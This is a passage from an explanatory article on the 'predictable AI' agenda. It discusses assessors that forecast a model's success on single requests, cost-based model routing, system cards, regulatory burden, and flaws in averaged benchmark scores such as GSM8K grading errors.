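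In the agenda's terms, the theorists supply the predictor and Kitware measures how well it predicts. But a theory has to meet a stricter standard than an assessor does. Suppose a theory guarantees that a model will get at most 5% of a certain kind of question wrong. If MAGNET finds 80 errors in a random sample of 1,000, the theory or one of its assumptions is almost certainly wrong, because chance would very rarely produce that many. An assessor with the same forecast would get a worse score, and its designers could retrain it on the new results. The theorists also try to predict what the model will output, which Zhou and colleagues consider harder than predicting whether the output will be valid.

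Kitware's account doesn't mention the predictable AI agenda, and the programme appears to have a separate origin. But both address the difficulty of knowing when a model that solves complex problems will fail at a simple one. A workshop on this problem, held on 10 July 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted more than 100 papers. The workshop is only partly independent evidence of wider interest, because several of its organisers take part in AIQ and one was a Kitware researcher.

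Stanford's public forecasting contest likewise uses the agenda's kind of prediction without referring to the agenda.

### Choosing between models

Companies with several language models have a commercial reason to predict success on single requests. *Model routing* means sending each request to the model that offers the best value. If a correct answer is worth $v$, and model $m$ has a predicted chance of success $p_m$ and costs $c_m$ per request, the router chooses the model with the highest value of

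$$p_m v - c_m$$

Suppose a correct answer is worth 30 cents, a small model costs 1 cent and a large one costs 10 cents. The table shows the expected gain in cents from three requests.

| Request | Small model's chance of success | Large model's chance of success | Gain with small model | Gain with large model | Router's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 26 | 18.5 | Small |
| Hard | 20% | 80% | 5 | 14 | Large |
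| Nearly hopeless | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | −7 | Small |

The router sends the nearly hopeless request to the small model, and the user gets an answer that is probably wrong. If a wrong answer did 30 cents of harm, using the small model for this request would lose 28 cents on average, so it would be better not to answer.

A router may not even have the information to warn of a likely failure. The large model is worth its extra 9 cents only if it improves the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points, so a router could learn to predict only this difference. Such a router would always choose the right model, but it could not distinguish the easy request from the nearly hopeless one, because the difference is five points for both. Routing can therefore use predictions for single requests without making a system's failures more predictable to its users.

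An assessor that estimates each model's chance of success separately could do both jobs. The agenda's researchers have used assessors to make similar choices. Hernández-Orallo lists a 2024 paper on using one to select AI agents for a team in a pursuit game. The small models in *RPRA* could also serve as routers, by passing a request to a larger model whenever they predict that their own answer will get a bad grade.

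### Laboratories and regulators

AI laboratories already forecast some of their models' results, but the examples from OpenAI and Anthropic mostly concern a model as a whole, not its response to a particular request. OpenAI's researchers replayed old ChatGPT conversations to predict how often a new model would misbehave. In 2026 both companies also published curves of their models' pretraining loss, which forecasters can extend to later models. Such forecasts fit the agenda's broad definition, but Zhou and colleagues put forecasts for a user's particular request at its centre.

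A laboratory could report this kind of predictability in a *system card*, its document describing a new model's tests and risks. It would have to specify a mix of requests, define validity and choose a prediction method. It could then report how well the method ranks successes above failures, how accurate its probabilities are, and what share of requests users could accept at a given error rate.

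General-purpose models receive different mixes of requests in different settings, so a laboratory's measurement of predictability on its own chatbot's traffic may not apply to a hospital that uses the same model for dosage calculations. The hospital knows more about its own cases and the harm that errors would do, so it may be better placed to build the assessor. Evidence of uptake might therefore appear in hospitals and companies that use AI before it appears in the laboratories' documents.

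Hernández-Orallo belongs to the scientific panel of the EU AI Office, which supervises the largest general-purpose models in Europe, and he reviewed parts of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. He supports the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI but has suggested improvements. His institute in Valencia joined the consortium of the US AI Safety Institute. These links give him opportunities to argue for predictability, but they don't show that any of these bodies requires it.

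A regulator that wanted to require it would have to consider the burden. In a 2026 article in *Science*, experts from the EU AI Office and other institutions discuss how much testing is proportionate. According to AI Evaluation Digest, they first ask whether an evaluation is suitable and necessary, then weigh its burden against its effectiveness. Publishing results question by question might meet this standard fairly easily, since developers have already run the questions. Building and updating an assessor for every important use of a model would be much more burdensome.

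### Predictability first, or alongside performance?

A developer that accepted the agenda's strongest claim, that predictability should rank above performance, would give up some performance to make a system more predictable, or hold back an accurate system because nobody could foresee its failures. Measuring predictability would not be enough. A regulator could require a minimum level of predictability without ranking it above performance, just as a car has to pass a brake test even if its buyers care more about speed.

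Even Zhou and Voudouris, who helped to write the agenda, have made a weaker demand elsewhere. *PredictaBoard* (2025), which they co-wrote, calls for researchers to evaluate predictability "alongside performance". The journal article, published in January 2026, again puts predictability first and calls for a "paradigm shift" in how people design, select and use AI systems.

Truong and colleagues want better forecasts mainly to measure ability, which would be useful even to someone who cared only about performance. Kitware also says its work aims to understand and guarantee performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* comes closer to the agenda's view, although it says the importance of predictability depends on how people use an agent. AI Evaluation Digest's contributors were unimpressed by the paper's finding that reliability has improved less than performance, which they thought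 everybody already knew. They also label its measure of predictability "(self-)predictability", presumably because it relies on the agent's own confidence rather than an outside forecast.

### Why averages persist

An assessor needs results for single questions, and these are harder to obtain than averages. The ADeLe study produced 241,620 results, which a leaderboard would reduce to 15 numbers, one for each model. Hernández-Orallo and others argued in *Science* in 2023 that aggregate scores and lack of access to results limit people's understanding of AI systems.

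Even when the detailed results exist, combining them usually takes a lot of work because testers store them in different ways. The EvalEval Coalition is trying to solve this with "Every Eval Ever", a standard format and a growing collection of results. The project could help people train assessors, whether or not they have heard of the agenda.

Testers also have a good reason to keep their questions private, because developers may train new models on published questions, which would inflate later scores. As a compromise, testers could publish each question's demand levels and the models' results, but not its text. ADeLe's assessors could learn from these records, but outsiders could not check the demand levels or try describing the questions differently.

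Leaderboards give developers little incentive to make errors predictable. If a leaderboard counts a declined question as an error, a model that guesses will score higher than one that declines, because some of its guesses will be right.

The averages can also be less trustworthy than they look, because an average alone doesn't reveal faulty questions. Truong and colleagues describe faults in GSM8K, a popular set of mathematics questions, such as a grader that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". They report that removing about 8.8% of the questions raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 80.9% to 94.6% and moved it from ninth place to second among 11 models. Removing questions cannot explain the whole rise, because even if the model had failed every question they removed, its score would have reached only 88.7%, which would put it seventh. Corrected grading of the remaining questions might account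 for the rest.

Average scores may become less useful for comparing models as more benchmarks become too easy. A study summarised in AI Evaluation Digest found that half of 60 language-model benchmarks were already saturated. When several models score 97%, buyers might care more about whether they can predict the remaining errors. But a model with that score fails only about 30 questions in a test of 1,000, which leaves an assessor few failures to learn from.
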